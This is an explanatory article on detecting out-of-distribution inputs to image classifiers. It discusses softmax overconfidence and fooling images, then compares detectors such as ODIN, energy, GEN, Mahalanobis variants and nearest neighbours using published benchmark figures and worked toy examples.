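Noise is rare among the pictures people upload, so Hein and colleagues also tested four normally trained classifiers on images from datasets not used in their training. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and SVHN contains house numbers photographed from the street. The last column gives the result for noise after a search changed each pixel value by up to 0.3 to raise the classifier's confidence.

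| Training collection | Mean confidence on its own test images | On other collections | On smoothed noise | On noise after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 49.2% to 82.1% | 46.3% | 100% |
| SVHN | 98.0% | 72.2% to 73.2% | 72.0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 73.8% to 80.0% | 82.5% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 53.1% to 59.2% | 61.4% | 100% |

The CIFAR-10 classifier's highest average confidence on unfamiliar images is 80.0%, for pictures of house numbers. It was trained on only ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and spreading its probability evenly across them would give a confidence of 10%. The developer's rule of rejecting everything below 80% would fail here, and a rule borrowed from another classifier might be worse. The CIFAR-100 classifier averages 75.1% confidence on its own test images, which is lower than the CIFAR-10 classifier's average on house numbers, so no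 single confidence threshold separates familiar from unfamiliar images across classifiers.

All four classifiers were still less confident, on average, about the foreign collections than about their own. This difference is the main evidence for the other side of the argument, and it disappears only in the last column, where a program had searched for images that produce high confidence.

### Inputs found by a search

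*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) used an evolutionary algorithm to search for images that a classifier labels with high confidence. The algorithm repeatedly made random changes to a population of images and kept those that gave the highest confidence in a chosen class. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the median confidence reached 99.99% within 200 generations, although the images looked nothing like digits.

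AlexNet, trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, was harder to fool. When the algorithm changed pixels independently, the median confidence after 20,000 generations was 21.59%, though images for 45 classes reached at least 99%. When it instead evolved formulas that draw regular patterns, the median was 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

Many of the patterns contained some feature of the predicted class. The image for "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the one for "starfish" combined orange with the blue of water. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that an image needs only the features that distinguish a class from the others, not the rest of the object. This fits the way softmax and cross-entropy work. Red stitching raises the score for "baseball" relative to the other 999 classes, and training on ImageNet never required the network to detect the ball itself.

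Classifiers newer than AlexNet still have this weakness. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the experiments on newer networks and added a simpler search that starts from a black image. This search reached a median confidence of 98.02% on ResNet-50 after changing 1.25% of the image, and 99.61% on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, after changing 3.62%. The transformer was the easiest network to fool, even though Hein's theorem does not cover it. Retraining the networks with fooling images as an extra class gave only partial protection, since the search still succeeded with more attempts.

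The errors are easier to check in a recent experiment that used no images. *Can AI Detect Life?* (Gupta and Adami, 2026) used digital organisms, short computer programs that can copy themselves. An earlier search had tested all 5.43 trillion programs of nine instructions and found 36,171 that replicate. The correct label for every possible input is therefore known, which is never true of photographs.

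Researchers trained a small network to tell replicators from other programs drawn at random, and it labelled 99.97% of the test programs correctly. They then changed one instruction of a program at a time, keeping each change that raised the network's confidence that it was a replicator. From random starting programs, the mean confidence rose from 0.0000 to 0.83 after 50 tries and to 1.0000 after 150. None of the 1,560 runs with the main network reached a real replicator, and most ended three or four instructions away from one.

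This network had a class for everything that is not a replicator, much like the "other" class a food app's developer might add. It was trained on about 29,000 examples of that class, or one in every 190 million possible programs. These were enough for it to classify nearly all random programs correctly, but not the unusual ones that closely resemble replicators. Several other methods, including random forests and logistic regression, were also vulnerable to this failure.

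Gupta and Adami wanted to know whether AI could recognise life in samples from other planets, and they warn of false alarms. They note that real instruments measure chemical spectra instead of sequences of instructions, so the experiment can only suggest a weakness in such systems. The starting value of 0.0000 is another reason for caution. In the accuracy test, the network mistook only two of 3,618 random programs for replicators, and errors became common only in a search designed to find them. Fooling images likewise prove that confident errors exist and are easy to find, which matters if someone attacks the system, but they don't show how often an ordinary upload will cause one.

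### Why confidence still separates many unfamiliar images

On common tests, published AUROC values for softmax confidence as an OOD score range from 75% to 99%, well above chance. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) examines why the method works this well despite its many known faults.

Their explanation begins with the last layer, where the logit of class i is, apart from the constant, the product of three numbers: the length of the class's weight vector, the length of the feature vector a, and the cosine of the angle θᵢ between them. A long feature vector means the network found strong signs of its known classes, and a large cosine means these signs occur in the combination typical of class i.

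Training a deep network teaches it to extract the features that tell its classes apart and to discard the rest. An unfamiliar image usually contains fewer of those features, so its feature vector tends to be shorter. Where some of the features do occur, they tend to form unusual combinations, which makes the largest cosine smaller. Pearce and colleagues summarise the effect for K classes in a simplified formula, with weight vectors of length 1:

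confidence = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−‖a‖ (1/(K − 1) + cos θ))),

where θ is the angle to the leading class. With ten classes, a feature vector of length 10 and a cosine of 0.9, the confidence is 99.96%. If an unfamiliar image halves the length and has a cosine of 0.5, it is 70%.

The formula assumes that the classes' weight vectors have equal length and point as far away from one another as possible. Pearce and colleagues prove that this arrangement minimises cross-entropy under certain assumptions, and they found that trained networks come fairly close to it. The arrangement also limits the harm caused by softmax giving the same output when all the logits shift by the same amount. The vectors sum to zero, so if the constants are zero, the logits of every image also sum to zero. The logits (8, 2, 1) then cannot occur, and weaker evidence has to appear as smaller gaps between the logits. The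 toy food classifier differs from a well-trained network because it has a weight of 1 for all three dishes. Real networks with many classes still depart from the ideal arrangement, because the weight vectors of related classes, such as breeds of dog, point partly in the same direction.

To test whether the arrangement matters, Pearce and colleagues trained a small network on three classes of handwritten digits, with the last layer's weights either free to move or frozen in various positions. Accuracy was about 99.5% in every case. The network detected unfamiliar images, in this case pictures of clothing, well only when the weights were free to move or frozen in the ideal position.

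A second experiment, by Pearce and colleagues, is relevant to the fooling images. They trained a network on black-and-white digits of 9 by 9 pixels and gave it roughly 100 million random patterns. The patterns with the highest confidence were noisy, but all of them had features resembling digits. At least for images this small, random sampling thus gave a more reassuring result than a directed search.

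The theorem that ReLU networks become extremely confident when inputs are scaled up far enough does little to explain their mistakes on ordinary photographs. In a two-dimensional plot, the obvious way to make a point unfamiliar is to move it far from the training data. Scaling a photograph, however, means increasing its brightness, which soon reaches the limit of the pixel range, and most unfamiliar images differ from the training data in what they show. This objection doesn't refute the theorem, nor does it account for the noise images that kept their high confidence after Hein and colleagues clipped them to valid pixel values.

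In their main test, Pearce and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on each of five small datasets and used the other four as OOD images. Softmax confidence had a mean AUROC of 87.7%, ranging from 78.6% for CIFAR-100 to 96.3% for MNIST. By comparing softmax scores with an estimate of how densely the training images fill the feature space, they attributed 4.2 percentage points of the shortfall from 100% to OOD images that landed in regions where softmax is too confident. They attributed another 7.4 points to OOD images whose features overlapped with those of training images. This division depends on the quality of the density estimate, but if it is roughly right, replacing softmax with a better formula could recover only the 4.2 points. The other 7.4 are lost before the last layer, because the backbone has discarded information that wasn't needed to distinguish the known classes.

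The two groups report similar results but interpret them differently. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, Pearce and colleagues report an AUROC of 85.4%, and Hein and colleagues report 85.0% to 87.2% on four collections of unfamiliar images. These scores are far better than chance, but the FPR95 in Hein's test was between 66.7% and 78.3%.

Both sets of figures also come mostly from image collections that have little in common with the training images. Pearce and colleagues warn that confidence may be less effective on other kinds of OOD image. For the food classifier, a bowl of noodles would probably be harder to detect than a car park, because it has more of the features that distinguish one known dish from another.

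## Detectors that score the classifier's output

The oldest family of detectors computes its OOD score from the classifier's logits or softmax values. Most of these scores add almost no computation, because the classifier already produces the logits and applying a formula to a thousand numbers takes far less work than running the backbone. They also need no training images, which a company that licenses a classifier may never receive.

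### Maximum softmax probability

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the classifier's confidence as the score:

S(x) = maxᵢ pᵢ

Researchers usually call the classifier's confidence in its predicted class the maximum softmax probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel knew that this confidence was a poor estimate of the chance of being right. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. But detection depends only on the order of the scores, and the classifier was more confident on most real digits than on the noise, so the AUROC was still 90%.

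| Classifier | OOD images | Mean confidence on OOD images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes (SUN) | 72% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 97% |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes (SUN) | 56% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 88% |
| Handwritten digits | Other handwritten characters | 86% | 96% |
| Handwritten digits | Printed characters | 92% | 85% |
| Handwritten digits | Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% |

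Noise and landscapes are far-OOD for the CIFAR classifiers, which partly explains their high AUROC values.

Confidence also helps to find mistakes on in-distribution images. It separated the CIFAR-10 classifier's correct answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 93%, and the CIFAR-100 classifier's with an AUROC of 87%. A low score can therefore mean that an image is out-of-distribution or that it is in-distribution but hard to classify. For example, a salad served on a pizza base may get a low score even though the food classifier was trained on both dishes. This overlap is convenient if a person reviews every doubtful image anyway, but otherwise the score alone doesn't show which cause applies.

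Two training runs with the same recipe can also produce detectors of different quality. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports results for CIFAR-10 classifiers that differ only in their random starting point. With ordinary cross-entropy training, using confidence to detect photographs of house numbers gave an average AUROC of 88.2%, with a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points between runs. In some runs the classifier labelled house numbers with high confidence, although they look nothing like its ten classes. A developer who trains one classifier can't tell from its accuracy how well its confidence will detect such images.

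### ODIN

Liang and colleagues kept the softmax score but changed both the temperature and the image before computing it. Their detector, ODIN, works in four steps:

1. Run the image through the network, divide the logits by a temperature T, apply softmax and take the largest value, S(x; T).
2. Work backwards through the network to compute the gradient of log S, which gives, for every pixel value, how fast log S would change if that value rose slightly.
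3. Move every pixel value by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises the score: x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T)).
4. Run the altered image x̃ through the network and compare S(x̃; T) with the threshold.

The label still comes from the original image.

The temperature is typically 1,000, far above what anyone would use for calibration. For K classes and a large T, the score is approximately

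S(x; T) ≈ 1 / (K − (1/T) Σᵢ (z_max − zᵢ)),

so the order of the images depends on the average gap between the largest logit and the others. At T = 1 it depends mainly on the closest rival. Suppose a classifier of dogs, cats and trucks gives a photograph of a dog the logits 6, 5 and 0, and gives an unfamiliar image the logits 5, 2.5 and 2.5. At T = 1 the dog has a confidence of 73% and the unfamiliar image 86%, which is the wrong order. The average gap is 3.5 for the dog and 2.5 for the unfamiliar image, so at T = 1,000 the scores are 0.33411 and 0.33389. The difference is minute, but the dog now scores higher.

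Liang and colleagues found this pattern in a real classifier. On a photograph of a dog, the classifier's logit for "cat" was close to its logit for "dog", while its logits for vehicles were much lower. On an unfamiliar image with one large logit, the remaining logits were close together. Raising the temperature beyond about 100 made little further difference.

Changing the pixels raises every image's score, but by different amounts. For a small ε, log S rises by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for ID images than for OOD images with the same softmax score, so the change moves the two groups' scores further apart. If ε is too large, the approximation becomes inaccurate and detection gets worse.

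ODIN's best-known result is for a DenseNet, a network with many connections between its layers, trained on CIFAR-10. The OOD images were crops from TinyImageNet, a collection of small pictures taken from ImageNet. With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0012, ODIN's FPR95 was 4.3%, compared with 34.7% for plain confidence. The gain was smaller with a wide ResNet, where FPR95 fell from 38.9% to 23.4%.

In an experiment that is more informative about unknown classes, Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and used images from the other 20 as OOD data. ODIN lowered FPR95 only from 84.1% to 81.1%, compared with a drop from 72.9% to 22.7% for the same network on the TinyImageNet crops. ODIN therefore helped much more when the unfamiliar images came from another collection than when they differed from the training images only in their classes.

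It is also slower than the other detectors in this family because each image needs two forward passes and one backward pass instead of a single forward pass. Computing the gradient requires access to the whole network.

### Tuning without OOD images

Liang and colleagues chose T and ε separately for each OOD collection. They set aside 1,000 of its images, tried ten temperatures and 21 values of ε, and kept the combination with the lowest FPR95. To do the same, the developer of the food classifier would need 1,000 examples of whatever users will upload by mistake. If the developer tunes the detector on selfies, the settings may be wrong for photos of car parks. Liang and colleagues report that the choice of tuning images appeared not to matter, but later work gives some reason to doubt this.

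In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues fixed T at 1,000 and used only ID images to choose ε, taking the value that gave the highest total score on ID validation images. They reasoned that a change that raises ID scores a lot should also separate them from OOD scores. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with shrunken TinyImageNet pictures as OOD images, this version of ODIN had an FPR95 of 48.1%, compared with 52.6% for plain confidence and 7.6% for ODIN tuned on OOD images.

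Tuning may not explain most of the difference between the tuned and untuned figures, because the tuned figure comes from another group's paper and probably from a separately trained network. With CIFAR-100 the order is reversed, at 57.4% with OOD tuning and 40.6% without it, so at least some of the difference must come from something other than the tuning.

Generalized ODIN also replaces the fixed temperature with one that the network computes for each image. Hsu and colleagues start from a rule of probability. The probability that softmax gives to "pizza" assumes that the image belongs to the known classes, so it is really a ratio:

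p(pizza | known, x) = p(pizza and known | x) / p(known | x)

For an unfamiliar image, the top of the fraction might be 0.09 and the bottom 0.1, which are both low but have a ratio of 0.9. The network therefore computes each logit as a quotient, zᵢ = hᵢ(x) / g(x), and the detector uses either the largest hᵢ or g itself as the score. Training includes no OOD images, so h and g are not guaranteed to behave like the two probabilities. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge this and use experiments to show that h and g often do.

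On the CIFAR-10 test above, the version of Generalized ODIN with the most consistent results cut FPR95 to 4.2% without learning from any OOD images. But the classifier needs a new last layer and must be retrained, so the method is no longer post-hoc. It can also lower accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-34's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 75.8%.

Hsu and colleagues then tested larger pictures from DomainNet, which shows the same 345 classes in photographs, sketches and other kinds of image. They trained a classifier on photographs of about half the classes. On photographs of the other half, plain confidence had an AUROC of 75.1%, ODIN 69.9% and Generalized ODIN 69.8%. On sketches of the known classes, confidence had 75.5%, ODIN 80.7% and Generalized ODIN 84.5%. Both detectors were therefore better than confidence at detecting a new style of picture but worse at detecting new classes, which is what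 the food classifier needs to do.

### Maximum logit

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, dropped softmax altogether and used the largest logit:

S(x) = maxᵢ zᵢ

The reason for using the largest logit instead of confidence was the number of classes. ImageNet has 1,000, many of which look alike, and a classifier may split its probability between similar classes even when a photograph is familiar. Suppose a dog gets a logit of 12 for each of two similar breeds and −2 for the other 998 classes. Its confidence is 50%. An unfamiliar image with a largest logit of 6 and −2 for everything else gets 75%. Confidence therefore ranks the unfamiliar image above the dog, an error that using the largest logit avoids.

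With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the average FPR95 fell from 41.3% to 35.8%. The test sets included random noise, on which both scores did well. The rates were higher on real pictures, falling from 68% to 56% on textures and from 66% to 63% on LSUN scenes. On CIFAR-10, where few classes resemble each other, the average AUROC rose only from 90.08% to 90.22%.

Maximum logit did no better than confidence when the OOD classes were closely related to the training classes. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a classifier trained on 365 kinds of scene, using images of 69 other kinds as OOD data. FPR95 was 88% with confidence and 89% with maximum logit.

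The largest logit equals the mean of all K logits plus (K − 1)/K times the average gap, which determines how ODIN ranks images at high temperatures. If every image had the same mean, the largest logit and the average gap would rank all images identically. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that the means for ID and OOD images are often similar, while OOD images have a lower largest logit and higher values for the others. The paper's detector, LogitGap, uses the average gap directly.

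### The energy score

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, took their score from the part of the softmax formula that disappears in the division. The name comes from physics, where the probability of a state with energy E is proportional to exp(−E), so low-energy states are the likely ones. If the energy of pairing an image with class i is −zᵢ, the probability of that class is its softmax value. The denominator of the softmax formula measures the total evidence for all the classes, and its logarithm is the energy score:

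S(x) = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

(Strictly, the energy of the image is the negative of this number.)

The logits (8, 2, 1) and (4, −2, −3) both gave a softmax confidence of 0.997. For the first set, the exponentials are about 2,981.0, 7.4 and 2.7. They sum to 2,991.1, and the logarithm of that sum is 8.003. For the second set, the exponentials sum to 54.8, and the logarithm is 4.003. The energy scores therefore differ by four, even though the softmax confidences are the same.

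Taking the logarithm of the confidence formula shows how the scores are related:

energy score = z_max − log(confidence)

With K classes, confidence lies between 1/K and 1, so the energy score is never below the largest logit and never more than log K above it. This maximum gap is 1.1 for three classes and 6.9 for a thousand. For the logits (8, 2, 1), the energy score is only 0.003 above the largest logit, and in such cases the two detectors give practically the same score.

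In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave a confidence of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 to an image of a house number, but their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. Across six OOD collections, using the energy score instead of confidence lowered the average FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01%. ODIN reached 35.71% on the same test, even though it needs tuning and a backward pass. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, the energy score gave a smaller improvement, from 80.41% to 73.60%.

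Liu and colleagues argue that ID images get higher energy scores because training raises the correct class's logit on them, and the score mostly follows the largest logit. They also call the score theoretically aligned with the images' probability density, meaning how common such images are in the training distribution, but this seems too strong. Cross-entropy, like softmax, does not change when the same number is added to every logit, so training does not guarantee that ID images get higher energy scores, although they often do.

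### When the energy score fails

The energy score helps when an unfamiliar image produces low logits with large gaps between them, but it fails when the logits are high. If a selfie got the logits (9, 3, 2) from the food classifier, its energy score would be 9.003, higher than that of a pizza with the logits (8, 2, 1). Scaling up the input of a ReLU network can also make the energy score fail, because the score can rise along with the confidence.

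The energy score did not improve every CIFAR result. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, it lowered AUROC from 88.50% to 85.22% on textures and from 91.89% to 90.96% on house numbers, although FPR95 improved on both. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, it raised FPR95 on house numbers slightly, from 84.59% to 85.82%.

With a thousand classes, many small logits can add up to a high energy score. Suppose a familiar photograph has one logit of 8 and 999 logits of −1, while an unfamiliar one has one logit of 5 and 999 logits of 2. Their energy scores are 8.1 and 8.9, so the detector wrongly ranks the unfamiliar photograph as more familiar. Ranking by confidence would be correct here, since confidence is 89% for the familiar photograph and 2% for the unfamiliar one.

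The early gains shrank on ImageNet. For a ResNet-50, Djurisic and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 66.95% with the confidence score, 56.48% with ODIN and 58.41% with the energy score. The energy score lowered FPR95 by about nine percentage points relative to confidence, half the reduction on CIFAR-10, and more than half of the OOD images still passed.

Some other ImageNet classifiers showed no gain. The supplement to *GEN* (2023) compares the scores on six of them. The values below are AUROCs averaged over four OOD datasets, one of which consists of images especially likely to fool ImageNet classifiers. DeiT, Swin and ViT-B/16 are vision transformers.

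| Classifier | Confidence | Maximum logit | Energy score | GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 76.97% | 78.44% | 77.44% | 80.00% |
| RepVGG | 78.02% | 77.47% | 76.29% | 81.33% |
| ResNet-50-D | 77.99% | 75.47% | 71.25% | 82.75% |
| DeiT | 79.44% | 76.77% | 72.81% | 84.61% |
| Swin | 87.58% | 88.42% | 87.81% | 91.46% |
| ViT-B/16 | 89.33% | 94.56% | 94.89% | 94.31% |

The energy score is the best of the four on ViT-B/16 but does much worse than plain confidence on ResNet-50-D and DeiT. The small logits explain part of this, since computing the energy score from only the largest logits improved it on most of the classifiers, though not on ViT-B/16. But maximum logit, which ignores the small logits, also did worse than confidence on RepVGG, ResNet-50-D and DeiT. On these classifiers, even the value of the largest logit must be a poor sign of whether an image is familiar.

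### GEN

Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023) returned to the softmax probabilities in *GEN* because these may be all a customer can see. Companies often sell access to a classifier without revealing its internal numbers or training data, and a customer who sees only the probabilities can't compute the energy score or run ODIN.

GEN stands for generalized entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread, and the usual version, Shannon entropy, is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes several relatives of it that researchers use as OOD scores. GEN sorts the probabilities from largest to smallest, keeps the first M and computes

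S(x) = −Σₘ pₘ^γ (1 − pₘ)^γ,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The recommended settings are γ = 0.1 and M = 100. A probability of exactly 0 or 1 contributes nothing to the sum, but a small departure from either contributes a lot. A probability of 0.1% adds 0.50, more than half of the 0.87 that a probability of 50% adds.

This makes GEN sensitive to how a classifier distributes the probability it does not give to the leading class. For example, two images might both have a confidence of 90%. For the first, the other 10% goes to a single class, as it might with two breeds of dog. For the second, it is spread evenly over 99 classes. With all remaining probabilities treated as zero, the GEN scores are −1.6 and −50.4, while maximum softmax probability gives both images the same score.

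The score uses only 100 classes because of this same sensitivity. Even a probability of one in ten billion adds 0.1, so 900 such classes would add 90 and outweigh the rest.

In the comparison on six classifiers, GEN has the highest AUROC on all but ViT-B/16. It averages 85.74%, compared with 81.55% for confidence and 80.08% for the energy score. This is a little surprising, since GEN uses only probabilities and so ignores the overall level of the logits, giving (8, 2, 1) and (4, −2, −3) the same score. That level can be informative, as it was on ViT-B/16, but on most of these classifiers the spread of the small probabilities was more informative.

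GEN's lead over confidence was much smaller on new test sets. With γ and M unchanged, GEN's average AUROC on two collections of scenes was 83.89%, compared with 83.08% for confidence and 78.11% for the energy score. Its average FPR95 was 63.66%, so nearly two thirds of the unfamiliar scenes would still have received an ImageNet label.

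## Detectors that measure distance in feature space

The logits leave out much of what the backbone computes. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the last layer turns 2,048 activations into 1,000 logits, so the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without altering any logit. If an unfamiliar image differs from the training images only in those directions, no score computed from the logits alone can detect it.

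Distance-based detectors use the features themselves. They rely on the assumption that familiar images gather in a typical region of feature space and unfamiliar ones tend to fall farther from it (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*). This assumption can fail when an unfamiliar image differs from familiar ones only in something the backbone has discarded.

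To set up such a detector, the developer runs the training images through the trained network once and stores either their features or a summary of them. The classifier does not change, so these detectors are still post-hoc. But a company that licenses a classifier without its training data needs the supplier to provide the stored features or summary.

### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, summarise the training features with one mean per class and one covariance matrix for all classes together. The mean μ_c is the average feature vector of the training images in class c. The covariance matrix is

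C = (1/N) Σᵢ (aᵢ − mᵢ)(aᵢ − mᵢ)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over all N training images and mᵢ is the mean of image i's own class. Its diagonal entries give the variance of each activation around the class means, and the other entries record how pairs of activations vary together. The OOD score of a new image with features a is

S(x) = −min_c (a − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (a − μ_c),

the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean.

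Suppose a classifier has two features that, for pizza images, vary independently around their mean with variances of 4 and 0.25. One image lies at (3, 0) relative to that mean and another at (0, 3). Both are 3 units away in ordinary distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 3²/4 = 2.25 and 3²/0.25 = 36. The first image is 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, which is common for a pizza, while the second is 6 standard deviations away.

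For a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes, the class means and the covariance matrix contain about 6.2 million numbers, roughly a quarter of the number of weights in the classifier.

The formula is connected to softmax. Suppose the features of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with its own mean and the same covariance matrix. The logarithm of the probability density for class c is then, apart from a constant,

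−½ aᵀC⁻¹a + μ_cᵀC⁻¹a − ½ μ_cᵀC⁻¹μ_c.

The first term is the same for every class, so softmax cancels it. The other two form a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, which is how the last layer computes a logit. The cancelled term depends on the image's position in feature space, so the Mahalanobis distance can keep evidence that the image is unfamiliar, which softmax removes.

Although Gaussian features with a shared covariance lead to a softmax classifier, a softmax classifier can have features with quite different distributions. Lee and colleagues claim only that the features might be Gaussian. As evidence, they found that on three small datasets, assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as using softmax.

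Their main experiment added two refinements. One shifts the pixels slightly to raise the score, as ODIN does. The other computes distances at several layers of the network and combines them using fitted weights. The results below are for a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as OOD images.

| Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 67.53% | 89.88% |
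| ODIN | 13.45% | 96.65% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 45.49% | 93.92% |
| With shifted pixels | 7.74% | 98.30% |
| With several layers | 8.55% | 98.37% |
| With both | 3.58% | 99.14% |

The plain distance was better than confidence but much worse than ODIN, so the refinements account for much of the result. Lee and colleagues tuned both the refinements and ODIN on 1,000 house-number images. When they tuned on images altered to mislead the classifier instead, the FPR95 of the full method rose from 3.6% to 24.2%, and for a CIFAR-100 classifier from 8.1% to 58.1%. ODIN tuned on OOD images had a lower FPR95 in these two tests, at 13.4% and 37.3%, although Lee and colleagues write that their method tuned on altered images outperforms it. Most later work uses only the features that enter the last layer.

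### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Plain Mahalanobis distance detects near-OOD images poorly. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports four such tests with a ResNet-18, in which the method averaged an FPR95 of 73.30% and an AUROC of 68.78%. In one test the AUROC was 54.6%, barely above chance. Adjusting the covariance matrix lowered the average FPR95 to 62.48%.

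*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) proposes a simpler remedy. The detector also fits a single Gaussian to all the training images, ignoring their labels, and subtracts the squared distance to that Gaussian from the squared distance to each class. According to *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022), the subtraction is meant to remove the effect of the overall shape of the training data.

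Suppose two equally large classes have means at (3, 0) and (−3, 0) and a variance of 1 in both directions. Only the first feature separates them, and the second might reflect lighting. An image of a known class in unusual light lies at (3, 3), and an image of an unknown class lies at (1, 0), between the two means. Their squared distances to the nearest mean are 9 and 4, so the plain detector ranks the image of the unknown class as more familiar.

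The Gaussian for all the images has its mean at (0, 0), with a variance of 10 in the first direction and 1 in the second. The squared distance to it is 9.9 for the familiar image and 0.1 for the unknown one. After subtraction, their relative distances are −0.9 and 3.9, so the unknown image correctly has the larger distance.

However, the correction also hides extreme values of the second feature. An image at (3, 10) has squared distances of 100 and 100.9, so its relative distance is −0.9, the same as the familiar image's. A detector like this should do better on near-OOD images and may do worse on far-OOD ones.

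For one ResNet-50 tested by Müller and Hein (2025) in *Mahalanobis++*, switching from the plain to the relative Mahalanobis distance lowered the average FPR95 on two near-OOD sets from 75.5% to 64.6% but raised it on three far-OOD sets from 32.2% to 61.2%. The 2021 paper that proposed the relative distance focused on near-OOD tests and reported AUROC gains of up to 15%, the largest on genetic sequences.

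### Feature length and Mahalanobis++

Müller and Hein investigated why Mahalanobis distance works well on some classifiers and badly on others of similar accuracy. SwinV2-B, a vision transformer, labels 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly, but its FPR95 with this detector on NINCO was 58.2%. Another vision transformer, ViT-B/16, labels 84.5% correctly and had an FPR95 of 31.3%. Its developers trained it with "augreg", a tuned combination of altered training images and limits on overfitting.

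Models differ in how much the lengths of their feature vectors vary. If features were Gaussian with a shared covariance, the lengths within a class would hardly vary, because the squared length is a sum of squared activations, and with many activations the random variations largely cancel. For 1,024 independent activations with mean 0 and variance 1, the length is about 32 and rarely falls outside the range from 30 to 34. SwinV2-B has 1,024 activations, but its lengths vary widely both within and between classes. The lengths in the augreg transformer are roughly as expected under the Gaussian assumption.

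On SwinV2-B, the detector scores images with short feature vectors as familiar, whether they are in-distribution (ID) or out-of-distribution (OOD). Müller and Hein tested this by multiplying the features of the OOD images by a factor and leaving the ID features unchanged. The detector rejected every OOD image when the factor was 2 and accepted every one when it was about one half. It also accepted them all at a factor of zero, where every OOD image had the same all-zero feature vector.

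The squared Mahalanobis distance from a training image to its own class mean averages exactly the number of features, here 1,024, because of how the covariance matrix is computed. The threshold has to allow for distances of that size, so the detector can accept the zero vector if some class mean is close enough to zero.

Plain black or single-coloured pictures also produce small activations, so a detector can miss them for the same reason. In 17 tests with such simple artificial images, Mahalanobis distance let through at least 10% of them in 10 tests on SwinV2 and in 14 on a transformer first trained on pictures with text.

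Pearce and colleagues attributed part of the success of softmax confidence to unfamiliar images having shorter feature vectors. Müller and Hein found that noise tends to have short vectors, but that the ordinary photographs in NINCO often have longer ones than ImageNet images. Length therefore does not reliably indicate whether an image is familiar.

Their detector, Mahalanobis++, removes it by dividing each feature vector by its own length:

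â = a / ‖a‖

The features (2, 1) and (4, 2) both become (0.89, 0.45), because they have the same direction. The developer computes the class means and the covariance matrix from these normalised features and then uses the same formula as before.

Normalising also made the shared covariance matrix fit better. For SwinV2-B, a measure of how far the variances of individual classes deviate from the shared ones, where zero is a perfect match, fell from 0.26 to 0.12. The model's FPR95 on NINCO fell from 58.2% to 31.3%, and it no longer failed any of the 17 tests with artificial images. For the augreg transformer, the measure was 0.05 both before and after normalising. The transformer's FPR95 on NINCO rose from 31.3% to 35.7%, as one would expect if normalising discards some information without improving the fit.

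### Nearest neighbours

The k-nearest-neighbour detector makes no assumption about the shape of the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) stores the normalised features of the training images and compares a new image with each of them. The score is the negative distance to the k-th closest:

S(x) = −‖â − â₍ₖ₎‖

Because all the vectors have length 1, this distance depends only on the angle between them.

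A larger k protects against odd training images. Suppose the features have two dimensions, and those of three stored pizza photographs point at 20°, 25° and 30°. A fourth stored image, a selfie mislabelled "pizza", points at 58°. A new pizza photograph points at 27° and a new selfie at 60°. With k = 1, each is 2° from its nearest neighbour, so they get the same score. With k = 2, the pizza is 3° from its second-nearest neighbour and the selfie is 30° from its own, which gives distances of 0.05 and 0.52.

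A very large k causes a different problem. ImageNet has about 1,200 training images per class, so with k = 2,000 the k-th neighbour of even a typical image must belong to another class. The distance then depends more on how close the classes are to each other than on whether the image belongs to one of them.

Memory is the main practical constraint. Storing 2,048 features for each of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images takes about 2.5 billion numbers, or 10 gigabytes at four bytes each, which is nearly a hundred times the size of the ResNet-50. Search time is less of a problem, since according to the 2022 paper, approximate methods can search billions of stored images in milliseconds. To save memory, a developer could store features for only a random sample of the images, but k should then be smaller too.

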